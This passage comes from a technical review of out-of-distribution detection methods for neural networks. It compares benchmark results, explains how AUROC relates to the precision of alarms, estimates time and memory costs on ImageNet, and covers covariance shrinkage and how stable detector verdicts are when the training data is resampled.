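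They also replaced the usual near and far labels with measured distances. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn every image into a feature vector, then clustered the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data. House numbers were mid-OOD for the CIFAR datasets but far-OOD for TinyImageNet. One weakness is that the OOD data included resized scenes of the kind that Zhang and colleagues exclude.

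For each test, the study ranked the scores by AURC, the average risk over all coverages, and by AUGRC, a variant that counts accepted mistakes as a share of all inputs. A Friedman test then checked whether the average ranks differed more than chance would explain. Suppose scores A and B each come first in three of six tests and C always comes last. Their average ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Under the hypothesis that the three scores are equally good, ranks this uneven would arise only about 1% of the time, so the test rejects that hypothesis. Pairwise comparisons separate C from the others but leave A and B tied. The study reports such groups of tied winners.

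The table shows the scores that appeared most often in those groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the classifier's own errors | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual length, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares a feature vector with a typical one for each class, fDBD measures the vector's distance from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide adjusts a logit-based score by similarity to the nearest training features. pNML depends on how easily the last layer could be refitted to produce each possible label. On the transformer, three methods (kernel PCA, the residual and ViM) measure how far a feature vector lies from a surface fitted to the training features. So reconstruction, which did poorly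 on complex images in the 2018 tests, works well on features that a transformer has extracted from the images.

The winning groups may be too narrow, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested all 231 pairs of the 22 scores at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. A correction would keep every winner in its group but might add some excluded scores. The normalized Mahalanobis score, for instance, rarely reached a winning group, although it beat the plain version in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons. In a separate test on ImageNet models, it was the best score more often than any other.

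Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse, in which training pulls the features of each class tightly around their mean and lines the means up with the classifier's weights. Neural collapse was much stronger in the VGG-13 networks than in the transformers. The researchers used eight measurements of it to predict, without any OOD data, a shortlist of good scores for a network. They fitted a predictor to the VGG-13 networks and used it to choose shortlists for ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best score overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score.

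That comparison makes the predictor look better than it is, because the shortlists had about eight scores each and a user without OOD data wouldn't know which of the eight was best. A random shortlist of the same length is a fairer baseline. Its gap was 1.46 for near-OOD data, compared with 0.93 for the predicted shortlist and 2.08 for the best fixed score. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

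There is better evidence that a detector's performance depends on the classifier itself. Krumpl and colleagues, whose work the study cites, tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. No detector was best for all of them.

### Three summaries in a driving simulator

Few studies directly compare autoencoders with one-class descriptions. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) compared them in CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitored network steered a car from camera images, so it was a regression network, not a classifier. The training data were 6,000 images from eight scenes with moderate rain and brightness.

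Their own detector used a β-VAE that encoded each image as 30 numbers. It kept the five that responded most to changes within the training scenes and scored each image by how far the distributions of those five lay from the prior. A martingale test combined the scores of the latest 20 images into a measure of the evidence for a shift. Two of the five numbers also served as separate monitors, one for rain and one for brightness, so that the system could identify the cause of an alarm.

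Ramakrishna and colleagues compared a β-VAE with Deep SVDD and an ordinary VAE that used reconstruction error. They tested each of the latter two as a rain detector, a brightness detector, and a pair that raised an alarm if either detector did. The single detectors mostly missed changes in the feature they had not been trained on. The pairs handled those changes well but could not distinguish a new road from heavier rain. In a scene with an unfamiliar road and ordinary weather, they reported a precision of 46% for the β-VAE and about 1% for the others.

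The new road was OOD, and the competing methods did raise alarms. They lost points because the test treated those alarms as claims about rain or brightness, so the 46% reflects identifying the cause of a change rather than detecting one. The paper also describes precision as the share of detected anomalies that are real, but its formula computes the share of real anomalies that the detector catches, which is normally called recall. It isn't clear which quantity the 46% represents.

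On one processor core, Deep SVDD took about 41 milliseconds per image, the VAE 53 and the β-VAE 74. The camera delivered an image every 77 milliseconds, so the β-VAE only just kept up. With all 30 code numbers, it would have needed about 400 milliseconds per image. The average delay before an alarm was 11 images for Deep SVDD, 12.6 for the β-VAE and 13 for the VAE, or between 0.8 and 1 second. Deep SVDD was also slightly quicker than a VAE in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking experiment.

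The evidence is limited, however. The test used only one ordinary scene and four shifted ones, each with 260 images, which the researchers replayed 20 times. They chose the thresholds from trial runs. The β-VAE also had a design advantage, because choosing its five code numbers required training scenes sorted by rain and brightness. On a small set of real street photographs, it flagged 65 of 70 images from a shifted scene, but the researchers did not compare it with another method on those photographs.

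### Crystals and a simulated lander

The post-hoc detectors that work on photographs almost completely failed on materials. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 of them on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours and predict properties such as stiffness. These are also regression networks, so training doesn't push their features to cluster by class. The OOD data were materials with a different composition or crystal structure, such as carbides or cubic crystals. Across 264 combinations of task, network and shift, the best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training example, averaged an AUROC of 53.1%. A normalizing flow reached 52.0%, the Mahalanobis score 51.3%, reconstruction by kernel PCA 51.2% and a one-class SVM 49.6%.

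To test whether the detectors or the features were limiting performance, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same features using the ID and OOD labels. For three of the five properties, even these classifiers did no better than chance. The shift was often visible in the chemical composition, but the network's features didn't preserve it, because predicting stiffness from average density and bond strength doesn't require information about whether a crystal is a carbide. For refractive index and shear modulus, the labelled classifiers averaged 60%, compared with 56% to 57% for the best detector. Yu and colleagues conclude that better detectors could help with these two properties, though a gap of three or four points leaves little to gain on average.

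The choice of shifts also lowered the averages. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's predictions were no worse on the OOD materials than on the ID ones, so there was little harm to warn about. In the other 153, detection was better when the error increased more. A doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error was associated with an AUROC about 18 points higher for cosine similarity, although the relationship was loose.

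In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, results varied much more between kinds of shift. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. At each step the program receives eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt. The tests covered nine kinds of fault, which began a third of the way through an episode. The average AUROC was 64.9% for the Mahalanobis score, 70.5% for an autoencoder and 87.4% for a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

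The averages combine very different results for different faults. When a fault moved the readings outside their usual range, a density estimate reached 99.7% and the Mahalanobis score 98.1%. When a fault only delayed the readings by several steps, the best detector reached 69.7%, because each reading was familiar on its own and a summary of individual inputs cannot detect that a familiar input has come at the wrong time.

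Mittag and colleagues also found a problem with how detectors are evaluated. Some scores rise during a normal episode, so when late, faulty steps are compared with early, normal ones, a detector can seem to detect faults when it is only tracking time. One detector had an AUROC of 81.2% on fault-free episodes when they labelled the later steps as anomalous. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free episode, and that detector's average AUROC fell from 90.1% to 53.9%.

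The model with the best AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the fault began, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal step. Faulty steps usually scored higher than normal ones, which is enough for a high AUROC, but they rarely scored above that threshold.

### What an AUROC means for alarms

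A lower threshold would have brought those alarms sooner, at the price of more false ones. How many false alarms a user can tolerate depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a share π of inputs is OOD, and a detector catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of ID inputs, then the probability that an alarm is correct is

P(OOD | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier threshold example, with 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, t = 80% and f = 5%, only 80 of 575 alarms are correct, or 14%. Yet the detector's AUROC is about 96% if its scores for in-distribution and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width. That is far above any value in the near-OOD columns for ImageNet. On the same assumption, a detector with ASH's AUROC of 78% would catch about 29 of the 100 OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate, and about one alarm in 18 would be correct.

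AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Accuracy and AUPR do, but benchmarks use a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than most users would meet. OD-test and *MOOD* use equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, and OpenOOD's largest near-OOD test for ImageNet has 49,000 OOD images and 45,000 ID ones. In an even mixture, 94% of the example detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% if one input in 1,000 were OOD.

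Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms correct, but the detector misses more OOD inputs. For half of the alarms to be correct in the example with 100 OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.5%, and the detector would then catch only about 45 of the 100. Comparing detectors at such strict thresholds can also reverse their ranking by AUROC, as it did for the normalized autoencoder of Das and colleagues.

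## How time, memory and data needs grow

Fitting a summary takes time once, storing it takes memory for as long as the detector runs, and scoring adds time to every input. A method can need little of one and a lot of another. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector needs almost no fitting, but it keeps a feature vector for every training image and searches them all for each input. Deep SVDD takes many passes through the training data to fit, and then scores an input with one pass through a small network.

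The table shows how each cost grows, ignoring constant factors. There are n training examples, d features and K classes. For a method with its own network, P is the number of weights, F is the number of multiplications in one pass through the network, and E is the number of training passes through the data. Kernel SVDD keeps s support vectors, a sparse autoencoder has a code of m numbers at each of L layers, and a diffusion model runs T times per input.

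| Summary | Fitting | Storage | Scoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | n²d to n³d | sd | sd |
| Deep SVDD | EnF | P | F |
| Autoencoder | EnF | P | F |
| Class Gaussians, shared covariance | nd² + d³ | Kd + d² | Kd + d² |
| k-nearest neighbours | none | nd | nd |
| Sparse autoencoders | EnLdm | Lm(d + K) | Ldm |
| Diffusion model | EnF | P | TF |

Marques, Swersky and colleagues give the time to fit kernel SVDD as proportional to n³d, for n training examples with d features (*On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection and One-Class Classification*). Im, Oh and Park describe the growth as at least quadratic in n (*Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification*, 2026). By these estimates, doubling the training set multiplies the fitting time by four to eight, while the time for one training pass of a network only doubles.

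Marques and colleagues list a scoring time for SVDD that does not depend on the size of the training set, which is true only if the number of support vectors stays fixed. If the description may exclude a share ν of the n training points, each weight αᵢ is at most 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, so at least νn of them must be positive. The points with positive weights are the support vectors, so for a fixed ν their number grows in proportion to n.

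The paper's table also lists kNN's fitting time as n²d, which applies when the threshold is set by scoring every training example against all the others. Setting the threshold with 1,000 held-out images instead takes only 1,000 searches.

For Mahalanobis scores, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a scoring cost of Kd², one matrix product per class. A shared covariance matrix C allows a shortcut. Let A be a matrix for which AᵀA = C⁻¹. Then

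(z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ) = ||Az − Aμₖ||²

The detector can compute every Aμₖ in advance. A new input then needs one matrix product, Az, and K ordinary distances, which gives the Kd + d² in the table.

### The costs for ImageNet

ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 gives each one 2,048 features. At 4 bytes per number, the memory requirements are as follows.

| Summary | Memory | Multiplications per input |
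|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Kernel SVDD, with 5% of images as support vectors | 0.5 GB | 131 million |
| Class means and one shared covariance matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Class means and a covariance matrix per class | 16.8 GB | 4.2 billion |

The means take up 8 MB of the 25 MB, and the matrix takes up the other 17 MB. Storing a separate matrix for each class takes more memory than storing all the training features.

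Kernel SVDD's resource needs look moderate in this table because they are greatest during fitting. The full kernel matrix has a similarity for every pair of images, 1.64 trillion in all, and would take up about 6.6 TB. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough. A solver can also compute parts of the matrix as needed, but it may then have to compute the same similarities repeatedly.

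The 2.6 billion multiplications for kNN are about two-thirds of the roughly 4 billion that a ResNet-50 uses to process an image. Reading the stored vectors can take longer than the arithmetic. A graphics card that reads one terabyte per second needs about 10 milliseconds to read them all once, although one read can serve a whole batch of images.

Fitting any summary of the classifier's features also requires running the classifier over the training images, unless the features are already saved. On ImageNet, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, roughly 1,000 times as many as computing the covariance matrix from those features.

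### Making the large summaries smaller

Keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors cuts the kNN store to 105 MB and the search to 26 million multiplications, but it also increases the distance from an input to its nearest stored vector. If the features fill a region of D dimensions, the typical distance scales as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of stored vectors, so with D = 30 it rises by about 17%. This affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so their ranking may change little, but keeping the old threshold would cause too many alarms. Random sampling can also remove every example of a rare kind of image.

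Approximate search keeps all the vectors but compares an input with only some of them. For example, an index might sort the 1.28 million vectors into 1,000 clusters and search the ten closest to the input. If the clusters are equal in size, this takes 1,000 comparisons to find the ten clusters and 12,800 to search them, about 93 times fewer than a full search. Memory use stays the same unless the index also compresses the vectors. If the true nearest neighbour is in a cluster that wasn't searched, the detector overestimates the distance and may flag an image that resembles the training data.

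Kernel methods can save time and memory when the similarity matrix has low rank. Let the rows of X be n normalized feature vectors, each with d features. The similarity matrix XXᵀ/n has n² entries, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of XᵀX/n, which has only d² entries. Pasarkar and Dieng use this identity to reduce the time for computing the eigenvalues from n³ to nd² + d³. For the ImageNet features, this reduces computation by a factor of nearly 400,000 and shrinks the matrix from 6.6 TB to 17 MB.

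The identity works because the kernel is a product of feature vectors. A Gaussian kernel has no such short feature vector, so the Nyström method approximates one by comparing each image with a fixed set of landmark images. With 2,000 landmarks, this takes 2.6 billion similarity computations instead of 1.64 trillion, and the detector stores only 16 MB of landmark vectors plus a matrix of similar size. But the detector's boundary can follow only the structure that the landmarks capture.

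The Vendi Novelty Score of Pasarkar and Dieng measures how much a new feature vector would increase the diversity of a class. An exact calculation would use a d × d matrix per class, but they keep only the strongest direction in each class and its strength. For ImageNet this takes about 8 MB and 2 million multiplications per input. That is a third of the computation for a Mahalanobis score with the shortcut above, a much smaller reduction than the factor of d between Kd² and Kd.

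A detector can store even less if it learns from the inputs it receives. *DART*, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), keeps two average vectors at each chosen layer, one for recent inputs that look ID and one for those that look OOD. For the five layers it uses in a ResNet-50, these take up 9,680 numbers, or 0.04 MB. But its accuracy depends on the share of OOD inputs in each batch. With ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist photographs as OOD data, the AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was OOD and 70.3% when a tenth was. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages slowly raised the second figure to 96.2%, but few users could arrange to receive balanced batches.

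### What grows with the classifier

A wider classifier produces longer feature vectors. Going from the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 to the 2,048 of a ResNet-50 makes stored neighbours 2.7 times as large and a covariance matrix 7 times as large, and inverting that matrix takes 19 times as long. Even with 2,048 features, the inversion takes only about 8.6 billion multiplications, as many as classifying two images, and it is done once.

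A classifier's computation also grows with the square of its width, d. A ViT-B/16 turns each image into 197 vectors, which pass through 12 layers with about 12d² weights each. Multiplying one vector by a d × d covariance matrix therefore takes about 1/28,000 as much computation as the classifier, whatever d is. Comparing the result with 1,000 class means adds a similar amount. So a Mahalanobis score does not take a larger share of the computation as a transformer gets wider.

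Using more layers can take more memory. Separate covariance matrices for all 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 would take 28 MB. A single matrix that also records how features in different layers vary together would take 340 MB, because its size grows with the square of the total number of features. The memory needed for sparse autoencoders grows in proportion to the number of layers. SAID uses four layers of the transformer, with 768 features and a code of 2,048 numbers at each. Its encoders and class means together take about 58 MB, more than half of it for the class means.

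An autoencoder that reconstructs images is a second network to train and run. Its size depends on the image and the autoencoder's design, not on the size of the classifier. For an autoencoder with one hidden layer of t units, Marques and colleagues count t + d + 2dt weights, where d here is the length of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 2,048 hidden units would need 617 million weights, or 2.5 GB. An autoencoder for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, with 128 hidden units, needs only 2 MB. Convolutional autoencoders need fewer weights for images because they reuse the same weights across the image, but they still multiply at each position. Even the small networks in the driving-simulator tests took 41 to 74 milliseconds per image on one processor core.

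When a detector uses a diffusion model, its computation grows with the number of times it runs the large network. The five-step path of Abdi and colleagues takes five passes. At every noise level, *DUO* needs one pass to denoise the image and 64 more for its 32 directions. With five noise levels that would be 325 passes, though the 64 can stop at an intermediate layer. Training doesn't require these repeated passes, because each training example usually receives one random noise level at a time.

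### Measured overhead

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) timed about twenty novelty scores in a program that corrects rotated or distorted inputs (*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*). The program uses up to 60 network evaluations per input to try many altered versions, and keeps the one with the lowest score. The table compares kNN with the energy score, which needs only the logits.

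| Data | Time per input with energy | Size of kNN store | Extra time for kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.89 ms | 211 MB | 26% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.90 ms | 198 MB | 21% |
| Sketches (TU Berlin) | 5.82 ms | 31 MB | 6% |
| 3D shapes (ModelNet10) | 35.84 ms | 7 MB | 4% |

The same search takes up a smaller share of the time when the network is slower. But the slower networks here also had much smaller stores, so the table does not separate the effect of network speed from that of store size. The 4% for 3D shapes is also within the noise, because softmax entropy and energy should take about the same time, yet entropy ran 10% faster on the same data. When Lindner and colleagues used part of ImageNet as the store, a neighbour search limited to the predicted class added less than 5%.

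They stored the vectors as 16-bit numbers, which halves the memory. They also tried FAISS, a library for fast and approximate search, but it was no faster on MNIST. It should help more with larger stores, though they did not measure this. A small summary can still be slow. Their Mahalanobis detector, which combined several layers, added only 5 MB on EMNIST but took 40% longer than the energy method.

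In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) measured the resources that extra layers require. Their method joins the normalized feature vector of the last layer to that of one earlier layer and fits a single Mahalanobis score to the result. It chooses the earlier layer from the training data alone, looking for a point where the network sharply compresses its features. They compared this method with the normalized Mahalanobis score and with X-Mahalanobis, which adds up distances from 12 layers and fine-tunes the classifier. The classifier was a ViT-B/16, and the AUROC is the average over five OOD datasets with ImageNet as ID data.

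| | Normalized Mahalanobis | MM++ | X-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Preparation | 16 seconds | 55 seconds | 29 hours |
| Scoring time per image | 0.0009 ms | 0.0020 ms | 0.0464 ms |
| Average AUROC | 89.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% |

Adding the second layer raised AUROC by 2.4 points and took almost no extra time. X-Mahalanobis gained another 2.1 points but took more than a day, nearly all of it for fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues copied its AUROC from the original paper, so the 2.1-point gain is less certain. The timings almost certainly leave out the time spent running the classifier. If the 16 seconds cover all of ImageNet, that would be 80,000 images per second, far more than a ViT-B/16 can process on the study's single graphics card. The scoring time would mean over a million images per second.

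*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) used all the layers of a CLIP model instead of only the last. With a large convolutional network, this raised the whole system's memory use by 12.4% and its time per image by 11.1% on average.

### How many examples a summary needs

Hossain and colleagues also fitted the normalized Mahalanobis score to 115,000 ImageNet images instead of 1.28 million. The AUROC on the five OOD datasets changed by at most 0.06 points. Pasarkar and Dieng report that their score keeps its performance with 1% of the training data, which for ImageNet is about 13 images per class.

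For the Mahalanobis score, 115,000 images can be enough because all the classes share one covariance matrix. The images' feature vectors contain 88 million numbers from which to estimate the matrix's roughly 295,000 entries. A score with a full covariance matrix for each class would need many more images. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so its covariance matrix can't be inverted unless it is modified. Pasarkar and Dieng use a separate matrix for each class but keep only its strongest direction, partly because the full matrix can be sensitive to noise in small classes.

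The usual modification is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which moves the matrix towards one with equal variances in every direction:

C′ = (1 − γ)C + γvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a formula sets γ from the training data. If two features have variances of 4 and 0.01, and γ is 0.1, the variances become about 3.8 and 0.21. A deviation of 0.3 in the second feature then adds 0.43 to the squared Mahalanobis distance instead of 9, so a small estimation error in that direction no longer dominates the score.

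For a single layer, shrinkage changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 points. For two joined layers, it raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 84.4% in a test with 115,000 unevenly distributed ImageNet images as ID data and corrupted photographs as OOD data. Hossain and colleagues attribute the need for shrinkage to having more features than images per class, but that can't be the whole reason, because the shared matrix has only 1,536 features and pools images from all the classes. A more likely cause is that the two layers partly repeat each other, which leaves some combinations of features with almost no variance.

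The accuracy of each class mean still depends on the number of images in that class. If a class follows a bell curve and its mean comes from n_c images, the error in the mean adds d/n_c on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input. With 2,048 features and 13 images per class, this adds about 158 to a typical distance of 2,048. Inputs keep their ranking if every class has 13 images, because all the distances rise by about the same amount. If one class has 5 images and another has 500, the additions are about 410 and 4, so members of the rare class look more novel only because their class has fewer images.

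### The chance that a verdict flips

Individual inputs can get different verdicts even when the AUROC is unchanged. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a single score depends on which training images were available. They used the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of a new training set. For a class with 400 images, it draws 400 at random from that class, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. Lee and Kang resampled every class this way, refitted the detector and scored the same inputs, repeating the whole process 200 times. The standard deviation of an input's 200 scores is its verdict instability, T.

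They applied this to a simple score, the distance to the nearest class mean plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the centre of all the data. Redrawing the images moves each class mean a little. A move towards or away from the input changes the distance, but a small sideways move hardly does. Leaving out the penalty, the instability is therefore approximately

T(x) = σ(u) / √n_c

where u is the direction from the class mean to the input, σ(u) is the standard deviation of the class in that direction, and n_c is its number of images. For example, let a class of 100 images have variances of 4 and 0.25 in its two features. An input that differs from the mean only in the first feature has an instability of 2/10 = 0.2, and one that differs only in the second has 0.5/10 = 0.05.

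The instability gives the chance that a different training set would reverse the verdict. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve and the threshold is λ, this chance is

P(flip) = Φ(−|S(x) − λ| / T(x))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose the threshold is 3.2 and an input scores 3.5. With T = 0.3, the score is one standard deviation above the threshold and the chance of a reversal is 16%. Four times as many images in the class would halve T and lower the chance to 2.3%.

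To test the square-root rule, Lee and Kang fitted the same ImageNet classes with different numbers of images. Going from 400 to 100 images per class should double the instability, and the median ratio was 1.96. Going from 500 to 25 should multiply it by 4.47, but the ratio was 4.20. The shortfall arises because, with few images, a new draw more often changes which class mean is nearest. They consider the rule reliable down to about 30 images per class. The evidence directly supports the rule only for this simple distance. A Mahalanobis score also requires estimating a covariance matrix, which adds error that the formula does not include.

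By this rule, reducing ImageNet from 1.28 million to 115,000 images, if evenly spread over the classes, would make the simple score about 3.3 times as unstable. Hossain and colleagues found a small change in AUROC for the Mahalanobis score, which is compatible with such an increase. Scores rise for some inputs and fall for others, and these changes can largely cancel in the AUROC, which averages over thousands of pairs, even though inputs near the threshold still cross it.

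Far-OOD inputs tend to differ from a class in directions where the class itself varies little, so their distances are among the most reproducible. A high novelty score therefore does not indicate an unstable verdict. When Lee and Kang set aside the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores, the remaining verdicts were on average 3.2% less stable on ImageNet than after setting aside inputs at random. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, they were 13.1% less stable. This comparison overstates the practical harm because it uses T alone and ignores the distance to the threshold. An unstable score far below the threshold still produces the same verdict almost every time.

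DermaMNIST also shows the effect of uneven class sizes. Its rarest lesion had 80 images and its most common had 4,693, so if both classes had equal spread, the verdicts for the rarest would be about 7.7 times as unstable. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's size in their formula with the average size, the formula explained 28% of the variation in instability, down from 92%. Halving the instability for the rarest lesion would take 240 more images of it, and extra images of the common ones would barely help.
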